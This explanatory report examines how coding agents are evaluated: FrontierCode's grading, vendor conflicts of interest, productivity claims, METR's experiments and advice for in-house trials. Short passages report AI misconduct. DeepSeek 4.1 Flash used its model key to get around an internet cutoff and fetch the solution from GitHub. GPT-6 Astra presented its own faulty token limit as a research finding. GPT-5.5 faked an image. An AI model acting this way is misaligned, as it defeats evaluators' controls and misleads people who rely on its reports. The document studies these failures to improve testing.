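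The small number of reviewers is a weakness. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the Sphinx and pytest results each reflect one person's judgement. However, the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points on scikit-learn and 23 on Sphinx, so a single harsh reviewer is unlikely to explain it.

The agents are also old, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, as the newest model. Every model ran in Epoch AI's harness, not in Devin, Q Developer or Droid. The 24-point gap is therefore not a reliable correction for scores published in December 2026. Code quality was already improving within the sample, so the gap may be smaller for current agents, but METR's data can't show by how much.

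### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Paying maintainers to review every new model's patches is slow and expensive. For its benchmark FrontierCode, launched on 8 June 2026, Cognition collects their judgement once, when they write each task. Cognition worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

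The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task. The grader has several ways of checking them:

| What the grader checks | How it checks | When the patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The requested behaviour | Adds hidden tests to the project and runs them | All of them pass |
| The build, formatting and existing features | Runs the project's own commands | The commands finish without errors |
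| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old, unfixed code | They fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much; a language model can also check where in a file the changes are | The changes stay within set limits |
| Style and design | A language model reads the patch against written instructions | Its rating reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the old code exposes any that can't detect the bug, because they pass even though the code is broken. A test that always fails would get through this check, so the grader also needs to confirm that the tests pass once the agent's fix is in place.

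For open-ended tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests or the application code to details of the agent's solution. In the pylint task described earlier, such a tool could have replaced `get_annotation` with the name the agent chose. This should reduce false fails, but the model may also weaken the tests by mistake.

Cognition has each task's author test whether the grader accepts wrong solutions or rejects valid ones. The author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looks for more ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Each author also has to write four solutions with scores spread from 0 to 100%, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. This process is more balanced than the screening for SWE-bench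 Verified, which did not ask reviewers to look for wrong solutions that pass.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, which affects quality but wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. Missing a non-blocker costs the patch that criterion's weight. Missing any blocker reduces the whole score to zero. Here is an example with invented weights:

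| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Blocker | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tests fail on the old code | Blocker | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Only permitted files changed | Blocker | 15 | Yes | No |
| Uses the project's existing helper | Non-blocker | 15 | No | Yes |
| Names are clear | Non-blocker | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | **85%** | **0%** |

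Each patch misses one criterion worth 15 points. Patch A scores 85, but Patch B scores zero because the criterion it misses is a blocker. Cognition runs each task five times and averages the results. If an agent produced three patches like A, one perfect patch and one like B, its score would be (3 × 85 + 100 + 0) / 5 = 71%. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker and so count as mergeable by its standard, which would be 80% here. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, so a score of 13% means that at least 13% of the patches were mergeable.

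### A working solution that scores zero

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages, and adds the prefix "warning:". The agent must then use this function for warnings throughout the code. Some of the existing warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function:

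```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, but Opus 4.8's version scores zero because it fails a blocker, the requirement to use the function for the whole message. Cognition's reason is that this version assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If a developer later changed the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to standard error.

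A maintainer could reasonably send this patch back, because the task says to "encapsulate all warning logs" and the patch's function handles only the first line of a warning. The requirement is fair but not entirely explicit, since an agent could read the instruction to use the function for every "warning: <message>" as covering only the lines with that prefix.

The zero is harder to defend as a measure of usefulness, because this patch needs only a few lines joined together but scores the same as one that doesn't compile. METR's estimate of progress towards a mergeable patch would score the two differently. The strict verdict matters more to a team that wants to merge without review, since a team that reviews every patch anyway would probably lose little time on the `LOG_WARNING` mistake.

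### Scores from version 1.0 to 2.0

At launch, Cognition reported scores on three sets of tasks. Extended has all 150 tasks, Main has the hardest 100, and Diamond has the hardest 50. Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

Because the sets overlap, these figures also give a rough score for the easier tasks. If Opus 4.8 used the same reasoning effort on each set, it averaged about 55% on the 50 tasks that are in Main but not Diamond, and about 87% on the 50 that are only in Extended. Most early attention went to the 13.4%, but the same model did very well on a third of the benchmark. Scores on Diamond also rose quickly, with Claude Fable 5 reaching about 31% at its highest effort setting later that month.

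Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, which reports only Main and Extended scores. This version allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect their harnesses.

Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 are easy to mix up. In mid-October, Cognition advertised Gemini 4 Argon in Devin with 60.5% on "FrontierCode 1.1", and two weeks later it gave the same model 47.5% under the same label. The lower figure is for Main, and the higher one is presumably for Extended. Similarly, Cognition announced its own model, SWE-2, with 50.0% on Main in September, then advertised Claude Haiku 5.5 with 58.4% in October. A reader comparing those two scores could wrongly conclude that Haiku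 was well ahead.

The scope criterion can also make a model's score fall while its pass rate rises. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 scores highest at medium effort. At higher settings it clears the blockers more often, but it also makes more unrequested changes, such as updating documentation, which lose points even when they are correct or useful. Some customers would welcome the extra documentation, and the pass rate is more useful to them.

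Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition, it draws on 55% more projects and its tasks have 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition also added more criteria for what it calls thoroughness, meaning things an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the task describes a bug in one piece of code and a closely related piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

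| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost much less than the others. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among these eight models. Its deficit to Astra grew from 3.3 points on version 1.1 to almost 19 points.

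FrontierCode's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged in 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% in version 2.0. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged changes, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers. Correcting such faults improves the benchmark, but it probably also makes the standard stricter than everyday review. METR's maintainers were similarly strict, rejecting about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged.

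Cognition has not reported how often maintainers agree with the automatic grader when they judge fresh patches without seeing its grade. METR's 68% suggests that they would agree well below 100% of the time, even with a very good grader.

### What "81%" refers to

In its launch post, Cognition uses the figure 81% for two different claims. It says twice that FrontierCode's false positive (false pass) rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, it says that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", where misclassifications include both false passes and false fails.

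The first claim is probably the intended one, because it names a specific benchmark and appears twice. Both could be true, but only if false passes and false fails fell by about the same percentage. The difference matters because false fails made up most of the errors Datacurve found in SWE-Bench Pro. If Cognition started from similar rates, an 81% reduction in false passes would cut them from 8.5% of runs to about 1.6%, but the change in false fails would be unknown. An 81% reduction in all errors would cut them from about 32% of runs to 6%. Until Cognition clarifies the figure, it is safer to read it as a claim about false passes only.

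The post calls FrontierCode's scores the most accurate ranking available. Fewer grading errors would make the ranking more accurate, but it also depends on the tasks Cognition chose, the weight given to each criterion and the harness each model ran in.

### When the vendor owns the benchmark

Cognition sells Devin, wrote FrontierCode and keeps its tasks private. It also trains models that compete on the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published on 10 September, led with a score of 50.0% on Main for its new model, against 50.9% for Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. The same post gave results on three benchmarks that Cognition does not own:

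| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 50.0% | 50.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 matched or beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the claim has support beyond Cognition's own test. But it scored less than half as much as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, a result that Cognition, to its credit, printed in the same table. "Nearly matches Fable 5.1" therefore fairly describes the FrontierCode result, but not how the two models compare in general.

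Cognition's choice of measure may also have helped SWE-2. Cognition compared the models' scores, and Fable 5.1 loses points for unrequested changes at higher effort settings even though its pass rate keeps rising. Fable 5.1's lead might have been larger if Cognition had compared the best pass rates. The 0.9-point gap also can't show that the models are equally good at similar work, because with only 100 tasks the margin of error on each score could be close to 10 points.

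A benchmark's owner can gain an advantage without cheating. Competitors see only a score, while the owner's researchers can see why their model fails a task. They may then improve the model's training in ways that suit the test, even if they never train on its tasks. The owner also decides when to release a new version and which result to emphasize.

SWE-2's score probably fell so far on version 2.0 because the model it was built from, Kimi K3, is weak on larger tasks, rather than because Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to version 1.1. Cognition built SWE-2 by giving extra training to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on version 1.1, that lead should have shrunk. This evidence is not conclusive, because the new version could still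 share features with the old one that favour Cognition's training.

Cognition has done several things that make the benchmark more credible. It published the grading method in detail, with a worked task, and offered to test any developer's model. It ranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 first at launch and Opus 5.5 first on version 2.0. It also released version 2.0 less than seven weeks after announcing SWE-2, and published the comparison in which SWE-2's score fell by more than half.

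Cognition sells access to other companies' models through Devin, which limits the harm of ranking those models first. It has used FrontierCode scores to promote Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to Devin's customers. In its funding announcement, Cognition presents itself as an independent "agent lab" that offers the best models from every developer, and a ranking with several companies near the top supports that pitch.

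The conflict of interest is more serious when Cognition compares products. Devin Fusion is a mode of Devin that uses expensive models for planning and review and cheaper ones for the rest. Cognition reported that Devin Fusion scored 63.2 on Extended at $1.43 per task, while Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 at $2.68. The result is useful if it holds up, but Cognition sells Devin Fusion and also wrote the tasks and set the criteria.

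Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks if one exists. FrontierCode partly meets this standard. Cognition describes its reviews and gives zero to runs flagged for looking up answers, but outsiders can inspect the hidden requirements only in the examples it has published. Opening the test to other developers lets them get a score but not check whether it is right.

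Cognition has a good reason for keeping the tasks private, because publishing them all would expose them to contamination. It could instead give them to an independent evaluator, who would run Devin and its competitors and ask maintainers to review a sample of the patches without seeing the grades. Epoch AI's FrontierCode page is not an independent evaluation, because it takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

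## Weighing reports from real use

Cognition and Amazon also cite reports from customers and their own engineers as evidence for their products. These reports cover things that benchmarks leave out, including private code, vague requests and the time people spend checking the result. But a claim that an agent saved time implies that the same work would have taken longer without it. Since nobody does the same job both ways, every such claim relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken. The table lists the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

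| Evidence | Example | What the agent is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | A customer's quote in a funding announcement | The customer's memory or guess |
| Usage count | 14,000 Citigroup engineers using Devin | Usually nothing |
| Observed pull requests | The share that projects merged | Other agents doing different work |
| Hands-on trial | A team gives an agent 20 tasks | The team's expectations |
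| Controlled experiment | A random draw decides which tasks may use AI | Similar tasks done without AI |

The order assumes that each study went to plan, but METR's second experiment did not. Weaker evidence can also be useful. In its introduction to a survey about AI use, METR (2026) points out that data from wide deployment costs little to collect and covers far more kinds of task than an experiment can, though selection effects make it hard to interpret. Surveys are also inexpensive, but people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

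### Testimonials and usage counts

Devin has a 4.3 rating from 82 buyers on the software review site G2. G2 also scores AI agents on its own standard tasks, but lists Devin as "Not evaluated". The rating is reasonable evidence that many of the people who chose Devin and took the time to review it like it, but weak evidence of how much work Devin finishes.

Counts of users or code are more objective, but they measure activity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, asked what this implies about research output, which need not grow as much as code because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in all of Kwa's economic models. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption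 is a large one, since an agent can easily write 200 lines where a person would have written 50.

### What Cognition and Amazon counted

In its 2025 "performance review" of Devin, Cognition reported that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. This compares Devin with an older version, not with human engineers. Cognition credits part of the rise to Devin's better understanding of large codebases. Customers may also have learned which tasks to give it, or the tasks may have become easier on average. The review omits the number of pull requests behind each percentage and how Cognition counted those still open.

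The vendors' most striking figures are about speed. Cognition supplied every row of this table except the last, which comes from an August 2024 description by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, of Amazon's upgrades of its own software.

| Work | With the agent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing security flaws at one customer | 1.5 minutes per flaw | 30 minutes, the average for the customer's developers |
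| Migrating data-processing files at a large bank | 3–4 hours per file | 30–40 hours for human engineers |
| Moving code off an old Java version | One-fourteenth of the time per repository | A human engineer; hours not given |
| Modernising a COBOL system at Mercedes-Benz | 8 days | 8 months |
| Upgrading an Amazon application to Java 17 | A few hours | 50 developer-days, described as typical |

The first row compares Devin's running time with a developer's working time, which leaves out the time an engineer spends reviewing each fix. If a review takes six minutes, the engineer's time falls from 30 minutes to six, a fivefold gain rather than the twentyfold one Cognition advertises. The bank's figure could instead be too low. Several Devins can work through the files at once, so the whole project may have finished far more than ten times sooner.

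New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?* reports that the eight-month baseline for the Mercedes-Benz project was an estimate rather than a measured time, and that the eight days came from a four-week pilot in which Devin analysed more than 200,000 lines of code. Estimates for old COBOL systems are often badly wrong, and a customer announcing a success has no reason to check whether its own estimate was too high.

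Jassy's most quoted number, 4,500 developer-years saved, is also an estimate. At 50 days per upgrade and 250 working days a year, it corresponds to about 22,500 upgrades. Developers would probably have left some of those applications on old versions of Java rather than upgrade them by hand. Any such upgrade is a real benefit, but it didn't save 50 days of work. Jassy also reported that developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated changes without editing them, which is better evidence because Amazon could count it directly.

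AWS advertised that Q Developer could speed up development tasks by up to 80%. Buyers can't budget on this figure, because a single very favourable task would be enough to make an "up to" claim true. The percentage is also ambiguous. A one-hour task takes 12 minutes if the time falls by 80%, but about 33 minutes if the speed rises by 80%.

Most of the large speedups come from migrations, upgrades and security fixes, where one set of instructions covers many similar jobs and a build or scan shows whether each one worked. Cognition says Devin does best on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It also says Devin can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish, usually does worse when the user keeps adding instructions, and needs people to check the logic of the tests it writes. Readers can reasonably give these admissions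 more weight than the speedups, since Cognition had nothing to gain by inventing them.

### Cognition's estimate of hours produced

Cognition has since tried to measure Devin's value more systematically. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reviews finished Devin sessions.

1. **It discards unproductive sessions.** If Devin opened pull requests and the customer merged none of them, the session counts for nothing. A classifier judges sessions that were never meant to produce a pull request, such as a search for security flaws.
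2. **It estimates the human time.** The agent works out how long an engineer with the right skills would have needed to produce the same output. It leaves out detours that only Devin took and anything the user had already worked out.
3. **It corrects the estimate.** The raw estimates were consistently too low, so Cognition fitted the formula h = 2.28 × m^0.923, where m is the raw estimate in hours. A raw estimate of 4 hours becomes about 8.2.

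To test this, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of the sessions to develop the system and 233 to evaluate it. The system's estimates correlated with the users' at 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, and about half were within a factor of two. Errors of that size matter less in a total over thousands of sessions. The users' total was 1.4 times the system's, which is why Cognition calls its figure conservative.

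The system's estimate is conservative only compared with users' guesses about how long the work would have taken them. Some of those guesses came from interviews with Cognition, and people who volunteer for such interviews are probably keener on the product than most. Cognition acknowledges both problems. The system also estimates the work Devin produced without subtracting the time people spent writing instructions and reviewing the results. A session that wasted an engineer's afternoon therefore counts as zero instead of lowering the total. Defects found after a merge aren't subtracted either.

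The amount of code an agent writes is weak evidence of the effort it saves. Among the 129 sessions with the necessary data, the number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation in users' estimates (on a logarithmic scale). A two-line fix can take hours of investigation, and a mechanical change can touch thousands of lines.

### Pull requests on GitHub

Public pull requests have an advantage over vendors' figures because anyone can count them. The largest collection is *AIDev* (2026), with 932,791 pull requests that agents opened in 116,211 repositories. Codex opened most of these pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the first version of the collection, in which Codex had opened 90% of the pull requests.

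Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 better-known projects. It covers five agents, but not Droid or Amazon's products. From this subset, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept the 7,156 closed pull requests that came from projects with certain open licences and had a review or comment from somebody other than the creator.

| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted |
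|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

The order of the agents in the table, where Devin is last, depends on the method used. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot only 45% and puts it last. Different filters can easily produce a gap that large between studies, for instance if one counts undecided pull requests as failures and another excludes them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model and put Claude first, though its lead over Codex was not statistically significant. In that model, the odds of a merge (merged pull requests divided by unmerged ones) were seven times as high for Claude as for Devin, while the percentages in the table imply a ratio of only 1.6.

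The agents are hard to rank mainly because they rarely work on the same projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 8.3% of the 2,807 projects received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. In the rest, an agent's acceptance rate depends partly on how strict each project's maintainers are.

Agents also get different tasks, which can reverse their ranking. Projects accept documentation changes more readily than most other changes, and they accepted 92% of Codex's. In the invented example below, agent A does better than agent B on both kinds of work but has a much lower overall rate because it gets most of the hard jobs.

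| | Documentation | New features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |
| Agent B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% |

People also start the agents in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how maintainers assign an issue to Copilot, which then opens a pull request itself, and how users give Devin work through Slack or a website. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. A developer who dislikes Claude Code's work can delete it before anyone else sees it, so only the better attempts become pull requests. Copilot and Devin therefore probably have more of their failures on public record.

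A merge doesn't establish that anyone reviewed the code. Only 39.7% of the pull requests in the subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. More recently, Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found that projects merged 60.3% of Devin's public pull requests from late June to mid-August 2026, and that 95.1% of the merged ones had no review record on GitHub. Some reviewers may have read the code without recording it, but this is a less demanding standard than the one METR's maintainers applied.

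From late August to mid-October the rate was 70.4%, or 58,822 of 83,590 pull requests, according to Amplifying's *Devin*. The ten-point rise in two months could come from improvements to Devin or from a few busy users with easy tasks. The rate is close to Cognition's 67% but doesn't confirm it, because Amplifying excludes private repositories, where most of Cognition's large customers presumably keep their code.

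### Teams that tried Devin

Hands-on trials involve far fewer tasks, but the testers know what they asked for and can describe what went wrong. In the best-known trial of Devin, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the research company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks that involved creating new projects, doing research, and analysing or changing existing code. Their report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, lists three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results.

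Devin's early successes included moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. In one of its failures, Husain and colleagues asked it to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service, Railway, didn't support. Devin spent more than a day on this and invented features that Railway didn't have. Husain and colleagues were also troubled that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would succeed at, since it failed at some that resembled the early successes.

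Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. The testers chose the tasks and judged the results themselves, and they did not time anyone doing the same work by hand. Most importantly, they tested the Devin of around the end of 2024, and its models have changed many times since. The trial is good evidence that Devin fell far short of its launch publicity at the time, but it provides almost no evidence about its current performance.

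*Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025), which describes a longer trial from the same period, is less critical. The writer, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, was also disappointed at first, but the company kept its subscription. The engineer learned to expect Devin to finish 30% to 50% of a job. Devin could still get stuck, for example by piling up simulated components to test one complicated function. Splitting the function into smaller ones worked better. Some of the failures attributed to the agent in a short trial may therefore come from the user's inexperience, although the hours spent learning are also a drawback.

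Newer models do much better on well-defined tasks. In Kryukov and Petrov's September 2026 test on Ruby on Rails, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 92% of its runs. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and each success cost about $1.30. However, they tested the model, not Devin, Droid or Kiro.

### METR's randomised experiments

Unlike all this evidence, METR's 2025 trial included a fair comparison with work done without AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

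The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. This gap is the strongest reason to distrust productivity figures based on users' own estimates, including the ones Cognition used to check its system.

The slowdown finding is badly out of date, because the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also working on code they already knew very well, so the trial doesn't show what happens when somebody hands a whole task to a current agent or works on unfamiliar code.

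METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
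| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that AI saved time. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts that presented the second row as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR had said its data was too unreliable for that.

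METR's study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," referring to issues that would take 20 hours without AI.

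An experiment can miss time savings if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each. Using AI for all ten would reduce the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer submits only the seven, the experiment will show no saving, even with perfect randomisation. METR thinks the actual bias is smaller, because most developers and tasks stayed in the experiment.

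Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished no tasks without it. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed with and without AI.

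METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and more than its estimates show, but that its data is very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, because the missing tasks are mostly ones on which AI would have helped. It is therefore fairly clear that the estimates are too low, but not by how much. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe in advance.

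### Tests on other paid work

Two newer tests measure AI against the standard a professional would have to meet. They test models in general-purpose agents, not Devin, Droid or Amazon's products, and much of the work is not programming.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt with no help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

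In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was studying. This would have misled anyone who trusted the report, and only someone who could have run the experiment themselves would find the mistake. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

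The November round added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The two new models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points behind Fable. The exact gap means little because the tasks were few and all came from one organisation, but it illustrates how two models can score about the same on benchmarks and differ at work.

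The Remote Labor Index is broader. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including software, architecture and video, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
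|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, a general-purpose agent | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, reported by Anthropic | 41.3% |

That is a rise from six to about 99 of the 240 projects in 13 months. Better models and an improved test set-up both contributed to the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, both with an added tool for operating graphical programs. Each project could take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable's prices are higher.

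The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It tuned this judge to match people's verdicts on older models, but the judge scored newer ones far too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5, where people gave 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch that. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a client would accept the work.

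A high automation rate would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelancer with a clear brief can finish most of them alone, whereas a software engineer often has to find out from colleagues what the task is.

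## Running a trial on your own code

A company can test an agent on its own code by assigning it tasks that the company's engineers have already finished. The agent fees can be modest. Kryukov and Petrov, for example, spent $491 on the 504 runs in their first report on Ruby on Rails. Engineers' time costs more, because they have to prepare the tasks and review what the agents produce.

### Stating the decision and drawing the tasks

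The team should first write down the decision it has to make and how large a difference would change it. Otherwise, it can later pick whichever measure favours the agent it already likes. "Which agent is best?" is too vague. In *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, Fullscript, a company whose software interprets medical lab results, asked which configuration was most useful per dollar on one repository under its safety rules. It therefore gave a value score of zero to any change that broke a safety rule, even if the change passed the tests.

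The decision also determines what to hold constant. A team choosing between Devin and Droid should test each product as its staff would use it, but a team choosing between two models should run both in the same harness.

The tasks should come from recent private work and be chosen by a rule that leaves no room for judgement, such as every fifth pull request that a person wrote and the team merged in the last three months. Otherwise, somebody who has used one of the agents for a year may unintentionally pick tasks it handles well.

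*Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes how engineers at Databricks, a data-platform company, selected recent human-written pull requests that had good tests and changed only a few modules. These filters make grading easier, but they exclude untested and sprawling code, where an agent may well do worse. Any sample of merged work also leaves out tasks that people abandoned. A team using similar filters should record how many pull requests they exclude, since the results may not apply to those.

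A realistic sample may contain many tasks that every agent can do. Fullscript matched its tasks to six months of commits and found that all three Claude models it tested solved the routine recommendation-logic tasks. The models differed on a minority of tasks that contained a subtle trap. A team can add hard tasks to distinguish between strong agents, but it should report those results separately because the added tasks don't represent its usual work.

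### Writing instructions and checking the tests

The instructions should read like the ones staff normally write, without extra polish. Epoch AI notes that Cursor built CursorBench from real user sessions and designed the tasks to be ambiguous. The best source of instructions is usually the original ticket, because its author did not yet know the solution. Descriptions of merged pull requests often explain the fix, so Gaba and colleagues rewrote them to give only the problem or goal and any constraints.

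If the trial uses hidden tests, the team has to check those tests too. Fullscript kept a coding task only if its test failed on the old code and passed with the human fix. Grading a plausible but inadequate solution also helps. *Run the Rails Agent Benchmark Yourself* (Medeiros, 2026) does this with a bug that prevented customers who signed up with capital letters in their email address from finding their account later. One obvious fix converts the address to lower case when the application saves it. That fix passed the two checks that looked at the stored address, but failed three that searched for the customer or tried to create a duplicate. A team with only the first two checks would have accepted it.

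### Closing off the answer

The agent must not be able to read the project's later history. Superconductor's top-ranked agent lost its lead because of such access. The simplest method is to copy the files as they stood before the human change into a new repository with a single commit, though this also removes older history that an engineer would find useful. Rajendhran describes a less drastic cleanup that keeps everything up to the starting point, deletes all later versions and links to outside copies, and blocks GitHub. An agent connected to the company's chat or ticket system may also find the answer there.

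Passwords and keys need the same care. In a September 2026 test, Kryukov and Petrov cut the agents off from the internet, but each agent could still access the key that connected it to its own model. In 22 of 60 runs, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used the key to prompt another model, which had web search, to find the application's code on GitHub. DeepSeek solved 37% of runs when it could access the key and 17% in a rerun when it could not.

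### Fixing the set-up and repeating the runs

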